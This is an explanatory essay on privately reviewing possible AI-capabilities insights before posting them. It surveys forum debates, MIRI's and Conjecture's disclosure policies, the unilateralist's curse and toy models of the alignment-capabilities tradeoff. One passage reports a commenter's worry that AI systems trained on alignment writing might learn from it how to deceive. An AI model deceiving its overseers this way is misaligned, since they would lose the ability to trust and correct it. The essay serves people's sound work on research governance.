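# Private review of possible AI capabilities insights before posting them

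## What the advice says and where it came from

Private review means showing an unpublished idea in confidence to a few chosen people and asking them whether to post it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, recommend it for capabilities insights. These are ideas or results that could help someone build more powerful AI systems, or build them sooner. The reviewers are usually experienced alignment researchers, who judge whether releasing the idea would do more harm than good, rather than whether the work is sound, as a journal referee would. There is plenty of written advice to seek such review but very little record of anyone following it, and nobody seems to have published a count of the reviews that authors asked for or got.

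In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022), the LessWrong user porby imagined a case that the advice has to handle. An independent researcher studying how models behave on inputs unlike their training data accidentally finds a trick that makes a network generalise much faster. When aimed properly, the trick does very well on benchmarks of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Unfortunately, it also improves raw performance. A two-billion-parameter model trained on the researcher's own workstation now predicts text better than text-davinci-002, which was one of OpenAI's large language models at the time.

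porby's fictional researcher thinks someone should know, on the off chance that the trick fits with other safety work. But telling the wrong person could bring advanced AI much closer, and the researcher is new to the field and has no close working relationships in it. The researcher's only plan is to send Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, an email consisting mostly of screaming.

porby admitted that the premise was exaggerated and expected real cases of the same shape to be far less alarming. The social half of the story needs no such discount. A reader replied that they had run into the problem a few days after starting this kind of research: they wanted feedback, mainly to avoid useless directions, and did not know whom they could safely ask.

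LessWrong, where porby posted this, is a public forum about reasoning and AI where anyone can register and submit a post. The Alignment Forum is its smaller sister site for alignment research. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post there directly, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. On either site, an author can show a draft only to selected people. They can also share a Google document instead, which is how porby understood researchers already handled sensitive work. Once published, a post is open to everyone. Search engines index it, archives copy it, and AI developers may scrape it into training data, so deleting it a week later does little to make it private again. An author who waits a week can still post, and this difference is a large part of the case for asking first.

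### Infohazards and exfohazards

People on these forums often call a capabilities insight an "infohazard". The word is short for "information hazard", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2011. LessWrong's page on *Information Hazards* gives his definition as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This definition is very broad, and Bostrom's typology includes entries for spoilers and intellectual property as well as artificial intelligence.

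One of his types, the attention hazard, matters a good deal to people deciding whether to post. MichaelA's *What are information hazards?* (2020) relays it as the risk that arises when somebody draws attention to a potent idea that is already "known". Someone looking for ways to do harm has an enormous number of ideas to search through, and a pointer to the promising ones saves them work. porby also described a milder case, in which a researcher's alignment project touches on capabilities results from an obscure subfield. The results are already in the literature, but the researcher suspects that mainstream AI developers have not noticed them and worries that a post would change that.

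In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022), Yudkowsky argued for reserving "infohazard" for the unusual case of information that hurts the person who learns it, such as a spoiler for a half-read novel. By contrast, knowing a cheap recipe for making nuclear weapons from household materials does the average individual no harm and might even benefit them, but society would much rather nobody knew it than everybody did. He worried that "infohazard" had picked up strange and mystical connotations from the individually harmful kind, and that people were now applying it to a much more mundane danger. After trying "sociohazard" and a reader's suggestion of "outfohazard", he settled on "exfohazard" for information that is harmless to the person who knows it but harmful if it spreads widely.

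The new word, "exfohazard", only partly caught on. One person who later reviewed the post had never heard anybody say it and thought it fair to leave "infohazard" to Bostrom and the biodefence researchers who use it in his sense, while a second reviewer uses "exfohazard" a lot. Another reader worried that people with selfish reasons for suppressing something could take advantage of a word that implies danger to the listener, and suggested that they should have to state their reasons up front.

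The distinction matters for private review, whichever term people adopt. A capabilities insight is an exfohazard, so reading it doesn't harm the reviewer. The risk is that the reviewer might tell others, the document might end up in the wrong hands, or the reviewer might be tempted to use the idea. An author can therefore show a dangerous idea to one careful person with little risk, which would make no sense if the idea harmed whoever read it.

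### MIRI's default of silence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had by then had a much stricter policy for several years. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, who led the institute, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and MIRI would usually release results because it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so.

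Soares described MIRI's work as deconfusion, which means making a muddled subject clear enough that one can state its problems precisely. He thought it was very hard to predict what a successful piece of deconfusion would unlock, and compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error can be. It makes no computation faster, and someone who discovered it could publish with a clear conscience. An engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability theory, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it throughout. If alignment insights resemble interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, but if they resemble probability theory, the answer is much less clear, and the consequences might take five or ten years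 to show. Soares concluded that this called for conservatism and "potentially very long delays".

Soares also had a psychological reason. People who knew that an idea might feed into capabilities were flinching away from having it. MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms where everybody understood that nothing would leave without a slow process and everyone's active support, and researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. This evidence deserves limited weight because it is self-report from a small group that already favoured the policy. Still, it suggests that review can help researchers think, as well as catch dangerous ideas. If they know an idea will be checked before publication, they can put off worrying until there is something definite to worry about. Soares said MIRI had gained from this even when the fears turned out to be silly.

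He listed substantial drawbacks: fewer chances to try out new collaborators, less feedback from outside scientists, harder fundraising, and the social and logistical burden of keeping secrets. He also granted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems, and that the longer MIRI withheld a result, the more likely someone else was to find it independently.

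This was an in-house rule for an organisation whose staff could discuss ideas with one another before anyone had to decide about making them public. It wasn't advice for people who post on forums, and an independent author has no such internal group of colleagues. The later advice kept the practice of showing an idea to trusted people before deciding whether to share it with everyone else. MIRI later changed course, and MIRI (2024) set out a strategy built more on policy and outreach.

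### Kosoy's call for a shared policy

In September 2020 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked for a publication policy that would serve people outside any single institute. She wrote that alignment work occasionally produces results with serious implications for capabilities, and that it seemed unreasonable to expect every researcher to work out alone which results to publish and what to do with the rest. Organisations might have internal policies, but as far as she knew they did not share or coordinate them. She wanted a policy to cover, among other things, what a researcher should do with a potentially dangerous result ("Circulate in a narrow circle? If so, which?") and where to go for advice on the decision. She said she had no good answers and hoped to start a debate.

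In the short debate that followed, one commenter doubted that any policy written in advance could beat judgement about the details of a particular result, since new insights are almost by definition things nobody planned for. The commenter made one exception, which was that any policy should tell people to "talk it out with a few senior people first" instead of going straight to personal judgement. Another participant, who had been "winging it" when deciding about their own posts, preferred guidance and resources to a policy, because authors who disagreed with a rule could publish elsewhere. Kosoy replied that she had always meant the policy to be voluntary. At most there could be soft enforcement, in which people who pledged to follow the guidelines would earn some trust, and those trusted enough would get to see unpublished work.

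Two years later Conjecture, a London company working on alignment, introduced its own internal policy by remarking that the forum still had much writing about infohazards but very few attempts to turn it into rules that organisations and individuals could follow. The people it thanked for comments on the draft included Kosoy, Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. The people who wrote about this subject were a small circle who read each other's drafts, and a newcomer like porby's researcher was not part of it.

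### The unilateralist's curse

The commenter who told Kosoy that people should consult senior colleagues was concerned that, without consultation, the person with the laxest standards decides what becomes public. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each release something, the one who most underrates the danger decides for all of them.

The arithmetic is simple and rather discouraging. Suppose ten people hold the same harmful idea, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it and posting it. The chance that all ten stay quiet is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that at least one of them posts is therefore

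1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40,

or about 40%, although every one of the ten gets it right 95% of the time. With twenty holders the figure is 64%. Extra care by the nine most cautious people does little about the tenth.

Suppose that everyone who is about to post asks one reviewer first, and that the reviewer wrongly approves one time in five. (This figure is invented; nobody has measured how often reviewers err.) Each holder's chance of posting drops from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a release drops to 1 − 0.99^10, a little under 10%. If only five of the ten ask, the chance of a release is about 26%. Review reduces the risk much more when everyone does it than when only a few careful people do, which is an argument for Kosoy's wish to have a shared policy. The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of review, because it assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the author's. Two people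 who learned the subject from the same posts may well overlook the same danger.

Wentworth raised a different doubt in July 2022. He pointed out that the curse applies only to an idea that many people have, and that such an idea probably can't stay secret for very long anyway. This seems right, and it is a reason against elaborate or indefinite secrecy, but it is a weaker reason against a quick check before posting. Even a temporary delay might matter if the insight is important, and an author usually doesn't know whether nine other people have had the same idea or none have. If none have, the curse doesn't apply, but the author still has a 5% chance of being wrong, which a second opinion can reduce.

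### "Ask someone who is more senior"

The plainest version of the advice dates from April 2023, when Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote about publication in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in that field try to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. Better understanding could help people check whether a system is safe but could also help them build a stronger one, so Hobbhahn and Chan asked how much of the work should be public. They found no general answer and argued that it depended on how much a given piece of work advanced alignment compared with how easily others could use it to advance capabilities.

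Their preliminary suggestions begin with caution by default, because "it's hard to unpublish". They advise authors who are unsure about the trade-off to "ask someone who is more senior", because assessing a specific project is hard, especially for junior people. They say only that contacting someone with more expertise, or reading the opinions they gathered from other researchers, "might give you a sense of the different considerations". So the senior person offers perspective and has no power to approve or forbid the post.

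They also told newcomers not to worry too much, because they thought it very unlikely that anyone's first project, particularly one without a mentor, could cause a lot of harm. They advised newcomers who were really convinced there was cause for concern to contact someone more senior.

Alongside this they recommended what they called differential publishing, which means matching the size and kind of audience to the risk of the work. Work with high capabilities potential should be "initially only circulated with a small number of trusted people and organizations", while low-risk work should go out widely. Sharing work with a trusted few is different from asking for a senior opinion, though the two are easily confused because both may involve emailing the same document to the same person. The trusted few are chosen as readers because the research will be useful to them and they will keep it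 confidential, whereas a reviewer helps decide whether anyone else should read it. An author who sends a draft without saying which they want may get careful comments on the experiments but no advice on whether to post.

Some readers thought the approach too cautious. One argued that publishing helps interpretability far more than capabilities because far fewer people work on it, and that LessWrong rewards excessive caution. Others replied that there was no special reason to think interpretability research harmless, and that its most successful results would be the most useful for building stronger systems. Neither side had much data. They disagreed mainly about how often an alignment result really is a capabilities insight. If this almost never happens, asking someone senior every time mostly wastes both people's time.

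The advice is hard to follow for people who are new to the field. Hobbhahn and Chan observed that the small circles in which researchers share confidential documents usually leave them out. Newcomers are the least able to judge their own ideas, so they have the most reason to ask for a review. porby had described the same gap seven months earlier, from the point of view of someone with an idea and nobody to send it to.

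## Deciding whether an idea needs private review

If every author sent every idea to a senior researcher, the few people able to judge them would have little time for anything else. An author therefore has to do a first sort alone. The sort doesn't have to settle whether posting would do harm. It only has to separate ideas that are clearly fine to post from ideas worth a reviewer's time, and four questions cover most of what people have proposed:

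1. Could somebody use the idea to build a stronger model, or to train one faster, without making a further discovery first?
2. Would the post contain an impressive working demonstration, or would people outside alignment read it because of who wrote it?
3. Would the post tell AI developers that a technique they have overlooked is worth using?
4. Would a specialist who was already trying to build advanced AI by the same route recognise the idea as a missing piece?

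An author who answers yes to the first question should show the idea only to a reviewer. If the answer to any of the others is yes, the author has a reason to ask for private review before posting. If all four answers are clearly no, the author can post the idea. Nobody seems to have tested questions like these on real cases, and the people whose arguments they draw on disagree considerably about how often the answer is yes.

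### Wentworth's three models

The first two questions come from John Wentworth, who in July 2022 described three models for deciding how private to keep alignment work. He wasn't very confident in them and wrote that he did not much trust his own judgement on security.

He called the first model "nobody cares" and thought it applied to most theoretical alignment work most of the time. He estimated that the median piece of research gets about zero citations, excluding self-citations. Hardly anyone goes to any trouble to use someone else's idea, so an idea will stay private by accident unless its author works hard to spread it.

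The reason is what Wentworth called the theory-practice gap, the work needed to turn a theoretical idea into a system that performs better. That work takes at least months, often requires further insights, and sometimes requires components that nobody has built yet. Most ideas that sound good to intelligent people fail along the way. Machine learning practitioners know this, so they ignore theory until a flashy demo shows that it works, though a strong reputation can draw their attention sooner.

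A theorist can mostly post without worrying if they publish no flashy demos, have little name recognition outside alignment, and aren't working on something that would immediately or directly advance capabilities by a lot.

Relying on obscurity works only if the obscurity lasts. If someone posts theory this year and an impressive demo two years later, the demo will lead many new readers to the old posts. Wentworth saw this as a commitment problem, because an author who relies on obscurity now may have to keep later work secret or avoid becoming well known. He didn't expect this to be a problem often, since most early theory will turn out never to have mattered for capabilities.

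His second model, "keep it to yourself", is for research that fails the third condition. Even a few readers are too many, because one of them might notice a large gain and produce the demo. Wentworth's general policy was not to publish such work, and possibly not to share it with anyone. Ordinary precautions would still be enough. He didn't mind much if a government could read his Google documents, since spies are unlikely to publish them.

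The third model, "active adversary", covers research that somebody might make a serious effort to steal. It applies only when an adversary is plausibly paying attention and the idea could bring immediate, direct and very large gains with no significant gap between theory and practice. Wentworth declined to give security advice for this case and hoped it would rarely come up.

These models concern how private to keep an idea, and Wentworth gave reviewers no formal role in them. A reviewer is most useful near the border between the first model and the second, where the author can't tell how direct the gain would be. The trick that porby's fictional researcher found is clearly a direct gain, because it has already made a small model better at predicting text. A theorem about which goals an idealised agent can have is usually far from producing one. An untested argument that some training signal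 ought to generalise better is harder to classify, and someone who knows what practitioners have already tried could probably classify it faster than the author.

Wentworth expected most secrecy to be temporary, lasting long enough to test the idea on some limited use. One reader asked what he should do if he had a way to make neural networks recognise inputs unlike their training data. Should he run a large demonstration on a standard image collection to learn whether the idea worked at scale, and then tell no one? A test shows whether there is anything to worry about, but it also creates the evidence that makes practitioners pay attention. A small private test seems better, and the author should ask for private review before running a large one.

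### Readers who know what to look for

The most damaging reply to "nobody cares" came from a commenter who was worried about pioneers, the few people trying to develop the next big idea long before it arrives, rather than ordinary practitioners. He compared AI to a contest to build the fastest man-made object, in which the current record-holder is a train and everybody is reading about a better train. Someone who wants to build the first rocket, but is stuck because he lacks heat-resistant tiles, ignores the train news and studies the obscure literature on tiles.

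A pioneer will recognise the idea without a demo or a famous author, because they are already searching for it. The commenter's ideal policy was to work out the whole path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), tell no one, and then avoid publishing any part of it. He admitted that this would be difficult.

Wentworth was basically convinced. Very little technical work existed on abstraction, his subject, so anyone searching for it could plausibly find his. He considered whether such a person would also have absorbed the warnings about alignment, but decided that someone could find his work without having done so. The commenter added that he took useful insights from scientists while ignoring what they wrote about alignment, and he imagined that other people read him the same way.

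This is where the fourth question comes from. It is the hardest to answer because it requires a guess about how somebody will eventually build advanced AI. An author with no such guess can at least ask whether the post fills a gap in a small literature, because a contribution is much easier to find among five papers than among five thousand.

Another participant thought the "nobody cares" model was self-defeating, because work that nobody reads can't help with alignment either. The author is unlikely to build an aligned AI alone, so the work has to reach whoever does build one. Other people also have to read it to extend it, and the field has to attract talented newcomers, many of whom want recognition from readers.

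Wentworth replied that work doesn't need to spread widely to reach people who know what to look for, and that people thinking hard about alignment are much more likely to ask the relevant questions than people just pushing towards AGI. This only partly answers the objection, because the ability to find obscure work is also what makes pioneers dangerous. Obscurity protects an idea when alignment researchers can see its use and capabilities researchers can't. That may well be true of a post about how a system might misunderstand human concepts, but it isn't true of a post about making networks learn more from less data.

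A third objection was that most alignment ideas look harmless one at a time but can advance capabilities when combined. An author might post 95% of them, then see that adding one new insight to the published work would clearly advance capabilities. Even if the author keeps that insight private, most of the pieces are already public, and anyone can supply the last one without thinking.

Wentworth disputed the size of this effect. He guessed that publishing 95% of the insights needed for some result would shorten the time until an outsider implemented it by perhaps 10%, and publishing all of them without a demo by perhaps 20%. He compared the published pieces to a software library that is 95% complete. Nobody uses such a library, and someone who needs the function will probably start again from scratch. But he accepted the core of the argument, which is that alignment work is most likely to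 matter for capabilities in the worlds where it turns out to be useful. An author is therefore most likely to regret a post when the research succeeded.

The percentages are one person's intuition, but the objection suggests that an author should judge a new idea together with what they have already posted. An idea that means little on its own may complete a line of reasoning for someone who has read the author's earlier posts.

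### Signs in the idea itself

Conjecture's internal policy gave five examples of what it called presumptive infohazards, meaning things its staff should treat as dangerous unless someone decided otherwise:

1. code that trains networks faster;
2. a new technique that trains networks faster;
3. a new and specific theory that leads to such techniques;
4. the fact that the company has used, built or deployed a technique from the existing literature to train networks faster;
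5. the fact that the company is interested in doing so.

The company regarded the first three as obvious. It included the last two because they draw more attention to harmful ideas that are already public, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The policy deliberately covered only direct risks from capabilities and left out anything that would merely embarrass the company.

Wentworth took nearly the opposite view of ideas that people have already discussed openly. He thought discussing such an idea again is probably fine, and that if it hasn't caught on yet, that is strong evidence it won't. His one exception was for people with a very large following.

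The two positions are closer than they look. Developers learn very little from a casual mention of an old paper. If they hear that a competent group is using the paper's method, they learn that the method is worth the months it takes to cross the theory-practice gap, and finding this out themselves often takes a lot of work. The third question is about this kind of news. An unknown author who writes "I find this old technique interesting" reveals much less than a company would by writing the same sentence, but may reveal just as much by posting a convincing graph.

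Conjecture's policy was that any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress should start out secret. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and whoever wanted to refuse had to justify the refusal. Such a low threshold is workable in a company because a named coordinator can reconsider the decision. For a lone author, "conceivably" would cover nearly everything, and Conjecture also held that 99% of ideas are material for other people's thinking and have no value unless shared. On a forum, a more practical threshold is whether an idea could plausibly lead to capabilities progress without much further work.

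All five examples are about training speed, so the list misses other ways an alignment idea can be useful to a developer. To identify more of these, *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) suggests asking whether other people would also like to use the idea, and how they could use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that score well. Alignment researchers worked on it as a way to give a system complicated human preferences. Developers wanted the same thing because a model that does what its users ask is a better product.

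More recently, another LessWrong writer gave a smaller example, the phrase "let's think step by step". Adding it to a question made language models reason better. It worked in many domains and helped motivate the training methods behind later reasoning models, although it had looked like a harmless way to get more out of an existing model. Anyone could try it within a minute, so there was no theory-practice gap to act as a safeguard. An author with a trick like this should answer yes to the first question, even though the trick involves no code or new theory.

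Researchers often underestimate how much one paper can add to capabilities because so many people work on them. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* uses robustness, which means getting a system to behave well on unusual inputs, as an example. It starts with roughly 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment workers, a ratio of a thousand to one. However, only about 50 papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2022 dealt with robustness in deep learning, so one good paper amounts to about a fiftieth of that work. Many of the 50 concerned tricks for present-day products, while somebody who takes AGI seriously will tend to choose questions that bear on it, which reduces the effective number to about ten.

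The figure of ten is admittedly a guess, and one conference is a small sample of a year's research. The direction of the argument is still convincing because it compares a piece of work with others on the same question, rather than with all AI research. The argument also applies only to work that amounts to a high-quality paper, which fits Hobbhahn and Chan's advice that newcomers needn't worry much about a first project. A beginner who answers no to the first question can usually post, but one who has measured an improvement should ask for private review, regardless of what first projects are usually like.

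It is better to go through the questions before starting the work than after finishing it. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* treats unpublished research as having only niche uses, so it advises researchers mostly not to look for results that would be bad for other people to know. Learning something surprising halfway through is a valid reason to hold back, and these cases most need a reviewer because the author had no reason to plan for them.

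### Weighing alignment against capabilities

Many ideas help with both alignment and capabilities. A reader of Wentworth's post recalled a rule that researchers should publish such work if its ratio of alignment to capabilities is better than the average of all current research. Nearly anything that helps with alignment would pass, because so much research only advances capabilities.

A toy model of this rule came out of the discussion. Suppose that somebody builds advanced AI once the world has C units of capabilities research, and that the AI is aligned only if the world has A units of alignment research by then. Everyone other than the author produces r units of alignment research for each unit of capabilities research. Without the author's paper, the world has rC units of alignment research when the AI is built.

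Now the author publishes a paper that adds a units of alignment and c units of capabilities. Other people have only C − c units of capabilities left to produce, and they produce r(C − c) units of alignment while doing so. The change in alignment at the finish is

[r(C − c) + a] − rC = a − rc.

The paper helps if a is greater than rc, or equivalently if a/c is greater than r. With r = 0.4, a = 1.5 and c = 2, the change is 1.5 − 0.8 = +0.7, so publishing is better under this rule.

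If C is 100, the world ends up with 40.7 units of alignment instead of 40. The difference matters only if the amount needed lies between those two numbers. If alignment takes 30 units, the AI is aligned even without the paper, and if it takes 60, the paper isn't enough.

The rule also depends on what the author is unsure about. The version above assumes the author has a good estimate of r but is unsure how much research the finish requires. If the author instead knows A and C but not what ratio other people will achieve, the paper can change the result only if r is close to A/C, so A/C replaces r in the test. If alignment needs as many units as capabilities do, A/C is 1, and the same paper now fails because its ratio is 0.75.

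Wentworth didn't accept the ratio test, at least on its own, because beating the average is not enough to survive. For example, if alignment and capabilities each need 100 units and every researcher matched this paper's ratio of 0.75, alignment would be at only 75 units when capabilities reached 100. The AI would be unaligned even though every researcher had passed the first version of the test.

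A second problem with the model is that it treats units of research as interchangeable. *A note about differential technological development* argues that alignment needs serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before, as well as work that many people can do at the same time. A field that has to rethink its approach three times will struggle to do so in five years, however many people join it. If so, two units of alignment research don't necessarily make up for one unit of capabilities research. The two units might be work that a larger field could have done quickly later, while the one unit left a year less for serial work.

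Nobody knows how to measure a or c for a real paper, so the test can't settle a close case, but it makes an author write down both sides of the tradeoff. Wentworth thought one side is obviously much bigger for most research, and he advised people to go by that instead of hunting for remote ways the other might matter. If an author has tried in good faith and still can't say which side is bigger, the idea is worth sending to a reviewer.

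### Leake's case for near-total privacy

In May 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake argued for a much stricter default. She thought basically all ideas about AI were potential exfohazards and should be shared only privately among trusted alignment researchers.

She believed that aligning a superintelligence is considerably harder than building one of any kind, and that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build one. She also argued that a design for an aligned system is only a few changes away from a design for an unaligned one, so research rarely helps only alignment. In her view, a good outcome depends on alignment researchers finishing first, and an idea that speeds up both groups may just bring a bad outcome sooner.

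Leake also thought that the direction of an effect mattered much more than its size, so work that seems too minor to matter still pushes the wrong way. She applied similar reasoning to ideas that are already public. If, say, 85% of the potential audience has absorbed an idea, she saw no reason to help it reach 87%. Labelling an idea as dangerous doesn't help, because the label still points readers to something powerful.

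She conceded that no infrastructure existed for sharing such research privately, and advised people to keep it to themselves in the meantime. An isolated author who follows this advice gets neither a reviewer nor readers. In the comments she was more moderate, explaining that she had wanted people to weigh the decision at all, since many post by default. She also thought that publishing tended to be good for work on what goals to give an AI, rather than on how to make it pursue them, though even this could backfire.

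Her critics mostly agreed that authors should be careful but rejected her conclusion. One of them, who was very sympathetic to caution, said it is hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities a lot, and harder still to get anybody to act on it. Researchers already have their own agendas and far more ideas than they can try, and they rarely know which ideas are correct.

Another critic observed that the history of deep learning is full of insights that worked for reasons their inventors misunderstood, and of brilliant insights that turned out to be useless. People outside the leading companies can't easily see how far the field has advanced, so they overestimate how new their ideas are. If they are too frightened to investigate, they never find out. The critic was arguing against secrecy, but this is also a good reason for review, because somebody closer to the frontier can often tell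 an author in one sentence that the idea is old or doesn't work.

The same critic said authors should think twice about publishing a better way to initialise a network, a trick that uses processors more efficiently, or a change to the training algorithm that adds little compute, once small or medium-sized experiments have confirmed the result. These are very close to the first three items on Conjecture's list, so the two camps agree on the clearest cases.

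Another reply used hypothetical numbers to show how much not publishing could harm safety research. Suppose there are more than ten times as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, and both groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities progress would rise by less than 10%. If they instead stopped publishing, and this halved their productivity, safety progress would fall by 50%. On these assumptions, not publishing seems to do far more harm than good.

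The weak point is the assumption that safety research helps capabilities no more than ordinary capabilities research would. One person offered RLHF as a counterexample, since it had helped turn OpenAI's text predictors into a product anyone could use. The reply was sceptical, and in a separate discussion another researcher argued that RLHF made little difference to the commercial race, because training a model on examples of followed instructions was an obvious alternative and ChatGPT took off largely because its interface was easier to use than its predecessor's. Others held that RLHF had removed an obstacle to commercial use and so drawn a great deal of money into AI. The best-known example of an alignment idea that helped capabilities is therefore still disputed, and one disputed example is a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

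Much of the disagreement is about how much good alignment research does. One critic thought this was the main point in dispute, because if existing work contributes almost nothing to alignment, even a small boost to capabilities makes publishing it a mistake. Someone who believes this has a reason to stop doing the research as well as posting it. Leake's conclusion depends on that premise, so someone who believes their own work is useful can't rely on it. For ordinary conceptual ideas, the critics seem to have the stronger argument, since keeping the ideas private has a definite downside and posting them does harm only if several unlikely steps occur.

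But they have to apply the same standard to themselves. The writer who brought up "let's think step by step" noticed that people proposing to improve a safety-relevant skill in AI systems are often confident that the work is easy and that the big companies have neglected it. When asked about side effects, they reply that capabilities research is hard and that its easy gains are gone. If the skill is useful for both safety and capabilities, these claims are hard to believe together.

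### What holding back does to thinking

Another objection to strict privacy is that it makes people reason badly. One LessWrong writer described people on the forum treating certain true thoughts as too risky to say aloud, even though no authority forbids them. When a conversation approaches a risky idea, people talk around it or, more often, drop the line of thought. Because topics in AI are connected, this leads to errors even in discussions that seem unrelated to capabilities. Some people would not mention a paper they considered a major advance, for fear of drawing attention to it.

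For example, another writer sometimes had reasons to think AGI was further off than many of his readers believed, but was unsure whether he could say so. To be convincing, he would have to list the abilities that current systems lacked, and someone could use that list as a research plan. Staying silent also did harm, because people who wrongly expect AGI within a few years make bad strategic decisions and suffer anguish. Some readers suggested that he share the list privately with a few trusted people, or say publicly that he saw obstacles without naming them. Such a vague statement gives other people some reason to change their minds, but they can't check it.

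This harm is serious and easy to underrate because nobody sees the conversations that don't happen. It doesn't justify posting everything, and the writer who complained about risky ideas agreed that he wouldn't publish the design of a strong AGI. He wanted people to notice that they can run an experiment, tell a few trusted friends and leave it there. MIRI's researchers had much the same freedom in its closed rooms. The harm is worst for people who have nowhere private to discuss their ideas. An unanswered worry about posting can get them into the habit of not thinking about the subject, so a reviewer's quick opinion would help them with more than the one post.

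### When the reader is an AI system

Wentworth's first model depends on human readers being short of time. One commenter pointed out in 2022 that a future AI system trained on the web would have time to read everything posted there. He thought this was mostly good in the case of alignment writing, which might make such systems relatively better at alignment research, though it might also teach them how to deceive. Another commenter thought the writing would have very little effect, because a system capable of taking over the world could come up with those ideas itself, and a little training text would not change its motives. Someone else asked whether some texts could bring dangerous models several months closer.

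AI agents that can search the literature, write code and run experiments raise a more immediate problem. The "nobody cares" defence relies on attention being scarce and on ideas taking months of skilled work to try, and such agents reduce both barriers. A developer who would never pay a researcher to try an idea from an obscure post might let an agent try a thousand such ideas. But the developer can also have agents generate and test their own ideas, and the more they find this way, the less any single post adds.

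Some invented numbers illustrate how the two effects offset each other. Suppose developers try 20 of 10,000 posted ideas a year, or 0.2%, and that trying a good one saves them three years. The expected speed-up from posting a good idea is then 0.002 × 36 months, or about two days. Now suppose agents try half of all posted ideas, but would have found the good one unaided within three months. The expected speed-up rises to 0.5 × 3 months, or six weeks, so holding back is worth about twenty times as much as before. If the agents would have found the idea within three days, the speed-up is only a day and a half, and holding back is worth slightly less than it was without agents. The result depends almost entirely on how soon somebody else would have had the idea, which an author can't easily judge.

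The effect will also vary by idea. The writer who discussed "let's think step by step" judged that AI systems were still poor at messy conceptual reasoning and unreliable on tasks where nothing tells them whether an answer is right. He also warned that even vague details about a technique can be enough for somebody to reproduce it. A trick that lowers a model's error on a standard test is easiest for an AI agent to check, because the test is scored automatically. A new way of thinking about what an agent is has no such score, and a person still has to recognize why it matters.

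This changes how an author should answer the first question. In 2022, "without much further work" meant without months of effort by a skilled engineer who had some reason to believe in the idea. It should now include ideas whose remaining work a developer could hand to an AI agent. An author with a short, testable suggestion about training should therefore seek private review, even if they are unknown and have run no experiments.

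## Choosing whom to ask, and how many

An author who decides that an idea needs review has to find someone who can judge it, will keep it private and has no strong reason to use it. Few people meet all three conditions. The newcomer who had replied to porby's *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* offered to keep a running research log that a mentor could read at leisure, but didn't know whom to trust with it. porby couldn't suggest anyone, and said that such advice took "both knowledge and a particular type of trustworthiness" and that very few people with both had time for frequent questions.

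### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer must know enough about machine learning to say what would probably happen if somebody tried the idea. For a training trick like the one porby's fictional researcher found, the reviewer needs to have trained models at a similar scale or larger. Many tricks help a small network but do nothing for a big one, and others are already standard practice. For a piece of theory, the reviewer needs some view of how people might eventually build advanced AI. Someone can be excellent at one and poor at the other, so the most famous alignment researcher isn't necessarily the right person to ask.

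Discretion is harder to check. Wentworth warned that belonging to the alignment community doesn't make someone safe to tell. He was concerned that members might run dangerous code, rather than that they might gossip. Nobody has a way to tell safe AI programs from dangerous ones, and he thought people inside the community were no better at it than people outside. Few of them are careful about what code they run, and he said he certainly wasn't. So a well-meaning reviewer might try the idea to see whether it works.

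He also gave a reason to trust members somewhat more. If the only aim is to stop an idea from spreading publicly, telling them is less risky, because anyone who passes on something they heard in confidence damages their own reputation. Conjecture relied on the same deterrent between organisations, and thought it was strong enough because alignment was a small field. But the deterrent works only if people can find out who leaked. That is harder when an author has told five people instead of one, because each can blame the others. The deterrent also does little to stop a reviewer from quietly using the idea at work without telling anyone.

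Conjecture told its staff to be more careful than usual around capabilities engineers, people with executive power, public figures, influencers, anyone with a history of sharing dangerous information, and anyone who doesn't take the danger seriously. An author can often check the last two by reading what a reviewer has posted. But capabilities engineers are also the people most likely to know whether a training trick is new, so a safety researcher who trains models for experiments is often a reasonable compromise.

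Reviewers need to be discreet at home too. Conjecture advised employees not to tell romantic partners about secret projects, because doing so makes every colleague decide whether that partner is trustworthy. An author who confides in a reviewer has to make the same judgment about the reviewer's household, usually knowing much less about it than a colleague would.

### Conjecture's outside approvers

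The most specific published proposal about whom to ask is in Conjecture's 2022 policy, which sorted the company's work into secret, private and public. Before private work could become public, every member of the project had to agree, and the members had to get approval from a strong majority of the "external trusted sources" they consulted. The policy didn't define "strong majority", and nobody seems to have reported a case of the company using the rule.

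The internal half of the rule gets harder to satisfy as a project grows. If each member has an independent 90% chance of agreeing to publish, three members will all agree 73% of the time, but ten only 35%. One reader noticed the same problem in the company's rule for moving work from secret to private, and preferred a requirement that grew more slowly with the size of the group. Another reader, from Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, disliked consensus decisions altogether and wanted one person to own each decision, which is already the case for a lone author.

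Conjecture named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples of outside approvers. It was still contacting people and had not announced that any of the four had accepted. Their jobs matter because an employer that trains large models could profit from the ideas a reviewer sees. Two of the four now have formal roles at such companies or at the bodies that control them.

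MIRI's staff page still listed Yudkowsky as a co-founder and board member in 2026. Wentworth was still doing alignment research that year, on how different minds come to use the same concepts, and he doesn't appear to work for a company that trains frontier models.

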